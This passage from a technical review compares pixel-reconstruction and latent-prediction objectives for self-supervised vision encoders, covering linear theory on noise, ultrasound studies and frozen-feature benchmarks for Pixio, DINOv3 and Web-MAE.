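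Van Assel and colleagues solve both problems exactly. With unlimited images, each solution ranks the directions by a score and keeps the top $k$. If a direction has variance $v$ in the noisy images and the augmentations add variance $a$ along it, the ranking follows

$$\text{joint embedding: } \frac{v}{v+a} \qquad\qquad \text{reconstruction: } \frac{v^2}{v+a}$$

The joint-embedding score is the share of a view's variance that comes from the image rather than the augmentation. The reconstruction score multiplies this share by $v$, so it also favours directions with high variance. Balestriero and LeCun's analysis of images with added Gaussian noise gives the same reconstruction score.

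In a simple example, the data has two directions, one useful and one that carries noise. The useful direction has variance 1, and the ordinary augmentations add a variance of 0.25 along it, so it scores 0.8 under both objectives. The noise has variance $g$, and the augmentations vary along its direction only through the fresh noise $\alpha\gamma'$. The noise direction scores $1/(1+\alpha^2)$ under joint embedding and $g/(1+\alpha^2)$ under reconstruction. An encoder with a single feature keeps the useful direction only if the noise direction scores below 0.8.

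| Noise variance $g$ | Alignment that joint embedding needs | Alignment that reconstruction needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | above 0.5 | none |
| 1 | above 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| 4 | above 0.5 | above 2 |
| 100 | above 0.5 | above 11.1 |

Reconstruction ignores faint noise even if the augmentations don't alter it, because faint noise contributes little to the error. The stronger the noise, the more the augmentations have to scramble it for reconstruction to ignore it. Joint embedding requires the same amount of scrambling at every noise strength. If the augmentations leave the noise untouched, however, joint embedding keeps even the faintest noise, because it is identical in both views and gets the highest possible score of 1. Sobal and colleagues' latent methods failed in a similar way when the background noise stayed fixed throughout a clip.

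Corollary 4.5 gives the general rule in terms of $\delta$, the lowest joint-embedding score among the useful directions, and $\eta^2$, the lowest reconstruction score. Reconstruction needs less alignment than joint embedding if every noise variance is below $\eta^2/\delta$, and more if every noise variance is above it. In the example, $\eta^2/\delta$ is 1, the variance of the useful direction. The corollary doesn't settle cases where some noise variances are below $\eta^2/\delta$ and others are above it.

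Van Assel and colleagues call the method that needs less alignment preferable in that it requires a researcher to know less about the noise. This does not mean that its features are better, since both methods keep the useful directions and drop the noise once the alignment is high enough for each.

More images cannot replace alignment in either reconstruction or joint embedding. But a supervised linear model with enough images learns to ignore the noise at any alignment, because images with the same label carry different noise. Van Assel and colleagues tested these predictions by applying the exact solutions to three sets of small images (handwritten digits, clothing and Japanese characters) and to gene-activity measurements from single cells. They reduced each dataset to 50 components and added 50 components of noise. Reconstruction coped with weak noise at any alignment but failed under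 strong noise, even with many samples. Joint embedding coped with strong noise once it had some alignment.

The rule also depends on the encoder's width. In the three-pixel example, an encoder with two features would keep both directions however strong the noise was, and a linear classifier could then ignore the noise. The theory, like the example, describes an encoder too narrow to keep both directions.

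### Noise that the encoder receives

In this model, the noise $\gamma$ is in both the view the encoder receives and the image the decoder has to output. The network can therefore copy the noise from its input, so the noise is predictable, though still a nuisance.

A masked autoencoder gains nothing by encoding noise that is independent from patch to patch, so the half of the corollary that favours joint embedding under strong noise doesn't apply there. It may apply to disturbances that cover many patches, such as fog, uneven lighting or a scanner's brightness setting. Even then it applies only loosely, because the corollary's model adds noise to its inputs instead of hiding parts of them, and its loss covers the whole image.

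Joint-embedding methods encode noise that both views share. Patil and Wang (2026), in *Breaking Noise Shortcuts in Self-Supervised Learning via Noise-Aligned View Generation*, passed eight noisy versions of each CIFAR-10 test image through trained encoders and measured how much the features changed. Strong Gaussian noise caused 11.5% of the feature variance, averaged over three joint-embedding methods. Their remedy, which estimates the clean image and then adds new, independent noise to each view, lowered the share to 6.3%.

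On real microscope images of cells, the remedy raised accuracy at identifying cell-cycle stage by up to 28.6 points. When Patil and Wang left out the new noise and gave the network only the cleaned images, accuracy was about the same as with no treatment. This supports the alignment condition, although they tested only joint-embedding methods, not pixel reconstruction.

### Corrupted photographs

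Van Assel and colleagues also trained deep networks on ImageNet-100 images corrupted at three levels of severity. They corrupted each image once and reused that copy in all 500 passes. They compared an MAE with two joint-embedding methods, DINO and BYOL, which train a network to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself on another view of the image. The table gives linear-probing accuracy at the mildest and most severe levels.

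| Method | Encoder | Pixelation (%) | Gaussian noise (%) | Zoom blur (%) | Average relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | ViT-Base | 64.9 → 46.8 | 61.6 → 44.8 | 64.1 → 51.3 | 25.1% |
| DINO | ViT-Base | 68.7 → 60.2 | 67.6 → 59.0 | 69.4 → 64.9 | 10.5% |
| BYOL | ResNet-50 | 66.7 → 58.7 | 67.2 → 56.4 | 70.1 → 63.8 | 12.4% |

The average drop was 15.9 percentage points for the MAE, 7.2 for DINO and 8.4 for BYOL. BYOL used a convolutional network, so its difference from the MAE could come from the architecture as well as the objective. DINO and the MAE used the same kind of encoder, and the gap between them is large and appears under all three corruptions.

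The gap is good evidence that corrupted training images do more harm to MAE features, at least when the features are tested with a linear classifier. It is weaker evidence for the theory's explanation, because each method kept its own default augmentations. DINO and BYOL use augmentations that include blurring and strong colour changes, while the MAE relies on cropping and flipping. According to the theory, augmentations that resemble the corruption protect the features, so some of the advantage of DINO and BYOL may come from their augmentations and not from the latent target.

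The corruptions also fit the model badly. Pixelation and zoom blur mostly remove detail instead of adding an independent disturbance. Gaussian noise does add one, but it is independent from pixel to pixel, so masked prediction gains nothing by encoding it. The MAE's accuracy still fell by 27.3% under Gaussian noise, so the noise must have hurt it in some other way. The noise hides useful content in the visible patches and makes the gradients noisier. The network could also have memorised the noise over 500 passes, because the corrupted copies never changed. The experiment doesn't separate these causes, and it has no supervised network trained on the same images to show how much information the corruption destroyed.

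Van Assel and colleagues tested alignment on CIFAR-10 by adding the corruption already in the data to the augmentations. For SimCLR, a contrastive method, this improved accuracy in 67.5% of 80 combinations of corruption and severity. For VICReg, tested on four corruptions, it helped in 85% of cases and raised accuracy under the heaviest fog from 43.5% to 70.9%. BYOL improved in 60% of cases. They did not repeat the test with an MAE, so only the linear experiments support the prediction that alignment also helps reconstruction.

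### Speckle in heart ultrasound

Ultrasound images contain speckle, a grainy pattern caused by interference between echoes from structures too small for the scanner to resolve. The grain looks nearly random and doesn't show the shape of the organ. If pixel prediction wastes capacity on random detail, the problem should show up on ultrasound images.

In *EchoJEPA*, Munim, Fallahpour and colleagues (2026) trained two ViT-Large encoders on the same 525,000 heart ultrasound videos. One predicted latent representations in the style of V-JEPA 2, and the other predicted pixels in the style of VideoMAE, the video version of MAE. They then froze both encoders and trained the same small attention-based network on each one's features.

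The latent model estimated the ejection fraction, the percentage of blood that the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat, with an average error of 5.97 percentage points, compared with 8.15 for the pixel model. It identified which of 12 standard views of the heart a video shows with 85.5% accuracy, compared with 40.4% for the pixel model. (Munim and colleagues list this gap of 45.1 points as a relative improvement of 45.1%, but the latent model's accuracy was more than twice as high.) The gap was much smaller for blood pressure in the right ventricle, where the latent model's error at one hospital was 5.01 millimetres of mercury and the pixel model's was 5.36.

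Munim and colleagues attribute the difference to speckle. They write that reconstruction models "must faithfully reproduce speckle to minimize their loss", and that this forces the models to memorise noise. The conditional-mean result contradicts the claim that they must reproduce speckle. The pixel model minimised squared error on hidden patches, so its best output for random speckle is a smooth grey patch.

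The claim could still hold in part. A network trained on each video about 160 times might memorise some of its speckle, although new crops and masks make this harder. Speckle is also not completely random, since it moves with the tissue from frame to frame, and cardiologists use it to track the motion of the heart muscle. But the pixel model's mask hid the same patches in every frame, so the network could not simply copy a patch's speckle from a neighbouring frame.

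Munim and colleagues tested robustness by darkening the deeper part of the image or adding a shadow, neither of which is speckle, and they did not measure how much speckle either encoder represents. These changes raised the latent model's error on a public dataset by 2.3% on average and the pixel model's by only 0.5%. The researchers attribute the pixel model's smaller increase to its error already being high.

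The other baselines also make speckle an unlikely explanation for the result on views. EchoPrime, which learns from videos paired with medical reports, scored 42.1%, and PanEcho, which learns from labels, scored 41.9%. Neither reconstructs pixels, and both trained on at least twice as many videos as the pixel model, yet they did hardly better. Something other than the pixel loss must have held them back, such as a poor fit between their features and the shared test, and it may have held back the pixel model too.

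### How well the pixel model was tuned

Munim and colleagues write that the two models differ only in their objective. The training settings that they list differ in several other ways.

| Setting | Latent model | Pixel model |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.000175 | 0.00000352 |
| Training updates, from the listed settings | 96,000 | 84,132 |
| Mask | Large blocks through all frames | Scattered patches through all frames, 90% hidden |
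| Blocks in the predictor or decoder | 12 | 4 |

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was about 50 times lower for the pixel model. A lower rate can be right for a different loss, but Munim and colleagues describe searching over learning rates only for the small test networks, not for pre-training. A minor discrepancy by comparison is that they report 84,000 updates for both models, while the latent model's listed passes add up to 96,000.

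The mask and decoder may matter as much as the objective. The heart-ultrasound pixel model had neither the larger masked groups nor the deeper decoder that greatly improved Pixio's features.

The starting weights may differ too. Munim and colleagues say both encoders started from weights trained on natural video, but they had to expand the pixel model's two-dimensional patch layer into three dimensions, which video weights would not normally need. The pixel model may therefore have started from an image network, which would have had to learn about motion at a very low learning rate.

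The pixel model's errors look like those of a poorly trained network. On the public dataset, its ejection-fraction error was 8.52 on the original videos and stayed between 8.51 and 8.58 however much Munim and colleagues darkened or shadowed them. This suggests the predictions hardly depended on what the videos showed.

Other researchers got better results with pixel models on heart ultrasound. In *EchoCardMAE*, Yang, Xu and colleagues started from a standard VideoMAE with a ViT-Small encoder and pre-trained it on the 7,465 training videos of the same public dataset, with a learning rate of 0.0001. They then fine-tuned the whole network to estimate the ejection fraction. The standard version had an error of 3.89, and their full method reached 3.78. Munim and colleagues' largest latent model, which has 1.1 billion parameters and was trained on 18 million videos, had an error of 3.97 with a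 frozen encoder.

The comparison is uneven because fine-tuning lets the labels correct weak features. An earlier supervised network had already reached 4.05 on this dataset. Still, the comparison shows that a model pre-trained on speckled pixels can produce accurate estimates, and it makes the frozen pixel model's 8.52 a doubtful measure of what pixel prediction can do.

*EchoCardMAE* also tests the speckle explanation more directly. Because speckle could lead a pixel model to reconstruct noise, the paper smooths the target with a median filter while leaving the input noisy. Restricting the mask to the fan-shaped area that contains the scan first lowered the error from 3.89 to 3.82. Smoothing the target then lowered it to 3.80, and adding a loss that makes clips of the same heart agree lowered it to 3.78.

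A gain of 0.02 points is tiny and may be due to chance. If speckle in the target took up much of the encoder's capacity, removing it should have helped more. Fine-tuning can hide differences in the features, so a test with a frozen encoder would be more convincing, but nobody seems to have run one.

Latent prediction may well be the better objective for heart ultrasound. It beat pixel reconstruction by a wide margin in the matched experiment, and another latent model identified views better than EchoPrime and PanEcho despite training on far fewer videos. But the size of the margin depends on the pixel model's training settings as well as its loss, and it doesn't show that speckle is the cause.

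### Frozen encoders on lung ultrasound

If latent prediction taught the heart model to ignore speckle, that ability might transfer to another organ, because speckle depends more on the probe and scanner than on the tissue. Geldenhuys, Jansen van Vüren and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Wrong Organ, Right Physics* by trying to detect tuberculosis in lung scans from 504 patients in Benin. They froze 17 encoders and trained the same classifier on the features of each.

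The main comparison was between the released EchoJEPA model, trained on heart ultrasound, and V-JEPA 2 with the same architecture, trained on ordinary video. The metric was the area under the ROC curve, the chance that the classifier scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. On 101 held-out patients, EchoJEPA was 0.16 percentage points behind, with a 95% interval from 3.54 behind to 3.21 ahead. Training on speckled videos gave no detectable advantage on other speckled images.

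Geldenhuys and colleagues repeat the claim that a pixel model has to reproduce speckle to lower its loss. Yet one of their best encoders was an MAE, a ViT-Large trained on ImageNet photographs. It scored 91.2% on the held-out patients, compared with 90.4% for the heart model and 90.6% for V-JEPA 2. This shows that features learned from pixels can work on speckled images, but it doesn't refute the claim, because the MAE never trained on ultrasound and so never had to predict speckle.

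The MAE's results also depended heavily on how Geldenhuys and colleagues passed its features to the classifier. With unmodified features from the encoder's class token, the MAE scored 85.1% in cross-validation, the lowest of all the encoders. Rescaling each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 raised its score to 88.8%, and raised the score of a variant that averages the patch features to 89.2%, the highest of all. Rescaling improved every encoder's score, by 1.2 points on average, but it helped the two MAE variants most. A poor score for frozen pixel-trained features can therefore be due to their scale.

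The study is too small to rank the encoders. The best and worst differed by about 2.5 points in cross-validation, and Geldenhuys and colleagues estimate that the data can only resolve differences of at least 2.7 points. They also used still images, repeating each one 16 times to feed the video models. Those models could not use what they had learned about motion, so they might do better on real recordings.

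### Which components the bottleneck keeps

A small synthetic experiment shows how easily a comparison on noisy data can mislead. In *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?*, Potapov, Shcherbakov and Kravchenko (2026) built a system with a hidden state of four numbers that rotate smoothly over time. A distractor, also four numbers, changes independently of the state and keeps 90% of its value from one step to the next. A network receives 20 numbers that mix the state and the distractor with a little random noise, and must compress them into four. They varied the strength of the distractor and measured how much of the true state a linear model could recover from the compressed numbers.

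As the distractor got stronger, a JEPA's score stayed high, while the score of a variational autoencoder, which compresses its input and then reconstructs it, fell to about zero. This fit the usual argument for latent prediction, but the JEPA had learned to predict the next time step, while the autoencoder had only to reproduce the current one. When Potapov and colleagues gave the autoencoder a predictor and trained it to reconstruct the next observation too, its score stayed at roughly 10 to 20% instead of falling to zero.

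Unequal tasks therefore caused part of the failure, but most of it had another cause. Random projections, which compress the 20 numbers without learning, did better than both autoencoders. Training for reconstruction made the four numbers encode the wrong content.

Principal component analysis showed why the autoencoder scored badly. The first four components did about as badly. As the distractor grew, the state moved into components five to eight, which recovered it better than the JEPA did. The distractor had become the stronger signal and filled the four available dimensions, but the reconstruction objective had not destroyed the useful content. Van Assel and colleagues' theory covers this case, in which the encoder is exactly as wide as the useful content. The problem goes away when the encoder is wider.

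Potapov and colleagues then designed an autoencoder with more than four numbers in its code. It reconstructs the observation from all of them, while a learned gate selects four to feed the predictor. The gate favours components that are easy to predict, so the distractor can stay in the code without being mixed into the predictive part. This gated autoencoder matched or beat the JEPA across the noise levels. It had trouble only when the distractor was absent, because the gate could then select a component that was always zero and therefore trivial to predict.

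The experiment weakens the general claim that reconstruction is bad for noisy data. The harm came from combining a narrow code with a loss that fills the code with the highest-variance components. Adding a gate to select components removed the harm while keeping the reconstruction loss. But the JEPA did not need a gate, and the gated design relies on knowing that the state has four numbers. Results also varied a lot between runs, and Potapov and colleagues did not try the gate on images or with nonlinear networks.

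Both successful methods also depend on the useful content being more predictable than the rest, which is true of this system by design. Littwin and colleagues' linear analysis similarly favours features that carry over cleanly from the visible part to the hidden one. If a distractor changed more slowly and regularly than the state, both the JEPA and the gate would favour the distractor.

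## What pixel reconstruction achieves at scale

*In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*, by Lihe Yang and colleagues, who built Pixio, argues that pixels hold information at every level, from colour and texture to objects and events, and that a general-purpose encoder should keep all of it. Yang and colleagues reject the division used in the experiments on noisy data, where a feature is useful if it helps recover a label or a hidden state and the rest of the input is a distraction.

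The way light falls off across the gravel beside the dog doesn't help anyone identify the breed, but it carries information about the slope of the ground and the direction of the sun. A network that estimates distances needs that information. Yang and colleagues show other cases in which a good prediction seems to require knowledge of the scene. In one, the model fills in a masked reflection with the mirrored person, and in another it restores a missing red area from the symmetry of the pattern.

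They also argue that pixel reconstruction builds in fewer human choices than other training signals, because people choose only which images to collect. Labels and captions record only what somebody thought worth naming, and methods that match features across altered copies of an image rely on a researcher to decide which alterations don't matter.

In this argument, "every level" can only mean everything predictable from the rest of the image, because squared error doesn't reward guessing the positions of individual pebbles. A network can also lower its loss a good deal by extending nearby colours, so a few impressive reconstructions don't show what the encoder has learned. Testing the features of large models gives better evidence.

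### Large masked autoencoders before Pixio

The original MAE already improved with encoder size, and its advantage over training from scratch also grew. He and colleagues reached 86.9% accuracy on ImageNet-1K by fine-tuning a ViT-Huge, and 87.8% with larger input images.

*The effectiveness of MAE pre-pretraining for billion-scale pretraining* (Singh, Duval and colleagues, 2023) applied the same recipe to 3 billion Instagram images and encoders of up to 6.5 billion parameters. After fine-tuning, a 2-billion-parameter encoder reached 87.8% at the standard image size and the largest one 88.3%. Larger encoders also benefited more from the bigger dataset.

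Without fine-tuning, a ViT-Large MAE trailed a network trained to predict hashtags by more than 10 points on linear classification and on tests with few labels. Singh and colleagues therefore trained encoders in two stages, first as MAEs and then to predict hashtags. A 2-billion-parameter encoder trained this way beat a 6.5-billion-parameter encoder trained on hashtags alone. The first stage worked just as well with ImageNet-1K as with billions of Instagram images.

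MAEs came to be used mostly as the starting point for larger training runs. Lihe Yang and colleagues list Segment Anything and SAM 2, which outline objects in images and videos, among the models that began from MAE weights. *Xray-Visual Models* (Mishra, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system that still starts with masked autoencoding, then trains on hashtags, and finally learns to match pictures with captions. It reaches 89.3% on ImageNet-1K, but that figure reflects all three stages, so it is weak evidence about the first.

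As with MIM-Refiner, a second stage compensated for features that simple classifiers could not use well. Pixio was an attempt to get good frozen features from pixels without a second stage.

### What Pixio changes

Pixio keeps the MAE's normalised-pixel loss and 75% masking ratio. Its largest encoder has 48 blocks and 5.4 billion parameters, and was trained on about 20 billion images, roughly ten passes through a pool of 2 billion web images. Pixio also uses the deeper decoder and larger mask groups that did well in the ablations described earlier, and has eight class tokens instead of the MAE's one.

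No loss acts directly on a class token, but the decoder can use it to rebuild the hidden patches. For a ViT-Huge trained on ImageNet-21K, increasing the number of class tokens from one to four raised k-NN accuracy on ImageNet-1K from 63.3% to 75.1%. With four tokens that the decoder could not use, accuracy was only 68.9%. Depth and segmentation scores barely changed in either case. The pixel target was the same throughout, so the gain in accuracy suggests that part of the MAE's weakness at classification lay in how the network summarised an image.

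Scale achieved little without these changes. Lihe Yang and colleagues trained a ViT-Huge on the same 2 billion images with the original MAE design and with their own. Their version reached 59.5% in the k-NN test, compared with 37.9% for the original. Its segmentation score on ADE20K was 46.8, compared with 37.2, and its depth error on NYUv2 was 0.321, compared with 0.392. Some of the poor performance of earlier large MAEs with frozen features therefore probably came from their design rather than from the choice of pixels as a target.

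### Choosing images by their reconstruction loss

Raw web pictures include a great many product photographs and scanned documents. To thin them out, Lihe Yang and colleagues first trained a Pixio model on the unselected pool and computed its reconstruction loss $l_i$ on every image. They then drew a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 for each image and kept the image if

$$l_i \geq u$$

An image with a loss of 0.2 has a 20% chance of staying, and one with a loss of 0.8 has an 80% chance. A product on a white background is easy to reconstruct, so it usually drops out.

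The weakness of this rule is that a high loss can also come from unpredictable content, where more training doesn't help. Scanned pages of text, for example, can have a high loss even though they all look much alike. Lihe Yang and colleagues therefore added a second filter, which removes images whose colour histograms have low entropy. Entropy measures how evenly the pixels are spread over the possible colours. A page that is 95% white and 5% black has an entropy of about 0.3 bits, while a photograph with its pixels spread evenly over 64 colours has 6 bits.

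The colour filter removes documents, but a close-up of gravel would probably pass both tests. The researchers ran into this problem when they tried selecting images by edge density, which they abandoned because grass, fabric and brick walls scored too high. Comparing each image's loss under a small and a large model might better measure what remains to be learned, because the unpredictable part would appear in both losses and cancel out.

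Selection helped all the same. The table compares ViT-Huge encoders trained with Pixio's design on different collections, each for 5 billion images counting repeats.

| Training images | k-NN accuracy on ImageNet-1K (%) | NYUv2 depth error (lower is better) | ADE20K segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, 1.3 million | 77.2 | 0.395 | 42.9 |
| ImageNet-21K, 13 million | 75.2 | 0.360 | 44.8 |
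| YFCC, 99 million | 59.2 | 0.345 | 44.6 |
| Web images, unselected, 2 billion | 54.2 | 0.351 | 44.7 |
| Web images, selected, 2 billion | 59.5 | 0.321 | 46.8 |

With LAION, another web collection, the same procedure also reduced depth error from 0.407 to 0.366. Both filters were applied together, so these figures don't show how much the loss-based rule contributes or whether it works for the reason given.

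The most surprising result is in the top row, where an encoder trained only on pixels reached 77.2% in the k-NN test. The ViT-Huge that He and colleagues released, also trained on ImageNet-1K, reached 55.0%. The k-NN test looks up neighbours among the same images this encoder trained on, which gives it an advantage over encoders trained on web data. But the same encoder was the worst at depth and segmentation. With the pixel loss fixed, changing the training images changed classification accuracy by more than 20 points.

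### Frozen features against DINOv3

The main rival is DINOv3, the 2025 successor to DINO. It trains the network to match features across altered views of an image and to predict a teacher's features for masked patches. Predicting those features is a form of latent prediction, but DINOv3 lacks I-JEPA's separate predictor network, so the comparison only indirectly tests the proposal LeCun favours.

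Lihe Yang and colleagues compared a 631-million-parameter Pixio encoder with an 841-million-parameter DINOv3 encoder. Both were distilled, meaning they were trained to reproduce the features of a larger network, which for DINOv3 had 7 billion parameters. The researchers froze each encoder and trained either a linear head or a DPT head, a larger network that combines features from four stages of the encoder. The KITTI benchmark contains street scenes recorded from a car.

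| Test | MAE, 631M | DINOv2, 1.1B | DINOv3, 841M | Pixio, 631M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYUv2 depth error, DPT head | 0.465 | 0.355 | 0.320 | 0.268 |
| NYUv2 depth error, linear head | 0.595 | 0.560 | 0.559 | 0.366 |
| KITTI depth error, DPT head | 2.740 | 2.424 | 2.386 | 2.210 |
| KITTI depth error, linear head | 4.419 | 4.425 | 4.944 | 3.494 |
| ADE20K segmentation, DPT head | 37.6 | 51.5 | 52.3 | 53.6 |
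| ADE20K segmentation, linear head | 35.2 | 49.0 | 50.3 | 50.2 |

Pixio leads by a wide margin on depth estimation and scores about level on segmentation. These results are clear evidence that pixel prediction can produce strong frozen features.

The gap under the linear head may depend on test conditions. The supplement to *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* lists the linear-head results that DINOv3's developers report for the same encoder: a depth error of 0.352 on NYUv2, slightly better than Pixio's 0.366, and a segmentation score of 54.8. They used larger images, and for depth they also averaged predictions over altered copies of each test image and had the head choose among depth ranges instead of outputting a number. Nobody seems to have tested Pixio in the same way. The result suggests that DINOv3's features contain the depth information, but not in a form that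 a linear regression on small images can use. An MAE has a similar problem with object categories, which a linear classifier struggles to read from its features.

The Pixio encoder in the table learned to match the features of the 5.4-billion-parameter teacher while receiving only half of each image, and never reconstructed pixels itself. This resembles the second stage of SALT, but SALT's students outperformed their teachers. Here the teacher is better at depth, with an error of 0.238 under the DPT head, and equal at segmentation, so the strong spatial features come from the teacher's pixel training.

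The smallest student has 86 million parameters, about a sixtieth of the teacher's. Its k-NN accuracy was 64.0%, against the teacher's 68.4%, but its depth error rose by more than half, to 0.373, so the smaller model lost mainly geometric accuracy. This is consistent with Balestriero and LeCun's concession that a large enough autoencoder has room for useful features beside the high-variance ones. However, the students' loss compared features, not pixels, so the result doesn't show what a small MAE gives up first.

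### Other spatial tasks, and where Pixio trails

Lihe Yang and colleagues also put each encoder into MapAnything, a system that works out a scene's three-dimensional shape and the camera positions from photographs. With two photographs of indoor scenes, Pixio scored 80.5 for camera position against DINOv3's 68.5, and its error in locating points was 0.041 against 0.051. Its lead in camera position was similar on outdoor and synthetic scenes. The researchers find this striking because Pixio trains on single images while DINOv3 trains on several views, though those views are altered copies of one photograph and so don't teach DINOv3 how a scene changes when the camera moves. On the synthetic scenes, the plain MAE had slightly lower errors than Pixio on two measures.

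Pixio averaged 78.4 across four sets of simulated robot tasks, compared with 75.3 for DINOv3 and 77.2 for R3M, a much smaller network built for robots. Pixio beat DINOv3 on three of the sets and lost on the fourth. The researchers chose the best way of reading out features separately for each model, so differences this small may partly reflect luck.

Pixio did less well in a test that follows the setup of Depth Anything V2, a system that estimates depth in any photograph. In this test, the whole network is trained on five synthetic datasets, then tested on real and animated scenes it has not seen.

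| Test set | DINOv2, 1.1B | DINOv3, 841M | Pixio, 631M |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYUv2, indoor | 0.046 | 0.044 | 0.041 |
| DIODE, indoor | 0.041 | 0.038 | 0.034 |
| DIODE, outdoor | 0.085 | 0.081 | 0.075 |
| KITTI, driving | 0.074 | 0.081 | 0.083 |
| Sintel, animated film | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.535 |

The figures are relative depth errors, so lower is better. Pixio's error on Sintel is more than a third higher than DINOv3's, but both models predict roughly correct depth for about 76% of pixels.

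Lihe Yang and colleagues attribute the KITTI result to the training data, since DINOv2 was trained on over a million street photographs and Pixio's training images weren't chosen to include them. That may be part of the reason, but Pixio beat both DINO models on KITTI when the encoders stayed frozen, so it doesn't lack knowledge of streets. In the supplement, encoders trained only on 1.5 million driving images did worse on KITTI than those trained on ImageNet-21K at nearly every masking ratio. The difference in street photographs also doesn't explain the result on an animated film.

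### Image classification

Pixio's weakest published results are in classification. The teacher's k-NN accuracy of 68.4% is respectable for a model trained without labels, but the Pixio encoder scores lower than DINOv3 in linear probing on ImageNet-1K. Fine-tuning just the last block narrows the gap substantially, as expected if much of the difference comes from how the features are arranged.

Lihe Yang and colleagues attribute part of the gap to data. They say DINOv3's developers included the ImageNet-1K training images and repeated them until they made up 10% of its training data. Yang's group also made classification a small part of its own evaluation, arguing that models trained with text now handle it better. Both points are fair, but the second means that most of the group's tests reward spatial detail, where a pixel loss should do best.

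However, data is unlikely to explain the whole gap. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) used the DINOv2 method to train models, without adding ImageNet, on 2 billion web images from MetaCLIP, whose collection procedure Pixio's team followed. Under linear probing on ImageNet-1K, a 1-billion-parameter model reached 84.7% and a 7-billion-parameter model reached 86.0%. Even with ordinary web images as training data, the DINOv2 objective evidently produces features that separate object categories well.

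### Pixels and latents on the same images

Fan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment, which the comparison with DINOv3 was not. They trained MAEs (Web-MAE) and DINOv2-style models (Web-DINO) of the same sizes on the same 2 billion images. They then connected each frozen encoder to the language model Llama-3 8B and trained the language model to answer questions about pictures. The table gives the average over all 16 benchmarks and over the four that require reading text or charts.

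| Encoder parameters | Web-MAE, all | Web-DINO, all | Web-MAE, text and charts | Web-DINO, text and charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 49.2 | 49.0 | 26.5 | 23.3 |
| 2 billion | 50.6 | 50.8 | 30.2 | 26.8 |
| 3 billion | 50.9 | 51.7 | 31.1 | 28.3 |
| 5 billion | 51.5 | 52.8 | 32.7 | 30.2 |

Web-MAE and Web-DINO both improve with every increase in size. Web-MAE is ahead on text and charts at every size, even though letters are the kind of fine detail that critics of pixel prediction want an encoder to leave out. Web-DINO is mostly ahead on other tasks. On questions about spatial relations and visual detail, it gained 4.2 points between 1 and 5 billion parameters, while Web-MAE gained 1.4.

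The largest MAEs fell slightly further behind, although they had the most capacity to spare and should have caught up if the pixel loss only wasted capacity. But Fan and colleagues used the original MAE recipe for the larger encoders, changing only the learning rate, which they lowered, and the warm-up, which they lengthened, to keep training stable. They also took features from the last block, which is not where an MAE with a small decoder gives its best features. Web-MAE may have improved more slowly with size for these reasons, and nobody seems to have compared how a Pixio-style model and a latent one scale on equal data.

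Longer training made Web-DINO, a latent-target model, slightly better at classification but much worse at segmentation and depth estimation. Fan and colleagues extended the 7-billion-parameter run from 2 billion to 8 billion images. Linear-probing accuracy on ImageNet-1K rose from 86.0% to 86.5%, but the linear segmentation score on ADE20K fell from 49.1 to 42.1 and the depth error on NYUv2 rose from 0.380 to 0.491. They did not train Web-MAE for as long, so it is unknown whether a pixel target would have prevented the decline.

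Pixio's colour filter removes many images that contain text, which may have weakened the model's ability to read, where pixel training has its clearest lead. Fan and colleagues found that training on more images with text greatly improved Web-DINO's reading.

### An outside comparison in 2026

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested 70 frozen encoders, including Pixio, with three small language models. They trained every combination in the same way and averaged the scores over 11 benchmarks. Encoders trained with text scored highest, averaging up to 55. The table shows some of the others.

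| Encoder | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B | SmolLM2-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixio, ViT-Large | 46.0 | 39.8 | 34.6 |
| Pixio, ViT-Huge | 36.1 | 33.7 | 37.0 |
| DINOv3, ViT-Large | 36.9 | 39.5 | 36.6 |
| DINOv2, ViT-Large | 43.1 | 36.3 | 37.5 |
| I-JEPA, ViT-Huge | 36.5 | 36.6 | 33.2 |
| Web-DINO, 1 billion | 44.3 | 43.7 | 40.0 |
| Web-MAE, 1 billion | 33.7 | 29.7 | 23.8 |

Pixio's ViT-Large scores 9 points higher than DINOv3's with one language model, the same with another and 2 points lower with the third. Pixio's ViT-Huge, the encoder from the depth comparison, scores lower than its ViT-Large with two of the three. Because the differences depend so much on the language model, they are weak evidence about the objective.

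The two Web models make a cleaner comparison because Fan and colleagues trained them on the same images. Web-MAE trails Web-DINO by 10 to 16 points here, but the same pair scored 49.2 and 49.0 in Fan and colleagues' own test. Fan and colleagues used a language model several times larger and tuned it on about ten times as many examples. A larger model with more tuning can probably use MAE features that a smaller one can't, much as a nonlinear probe gets more out of them than a linear one. SmolLM2 hardly used Web-MAE's features at all, scoring 1.5 for captions on COCO against 65.8 with Web-DINO.
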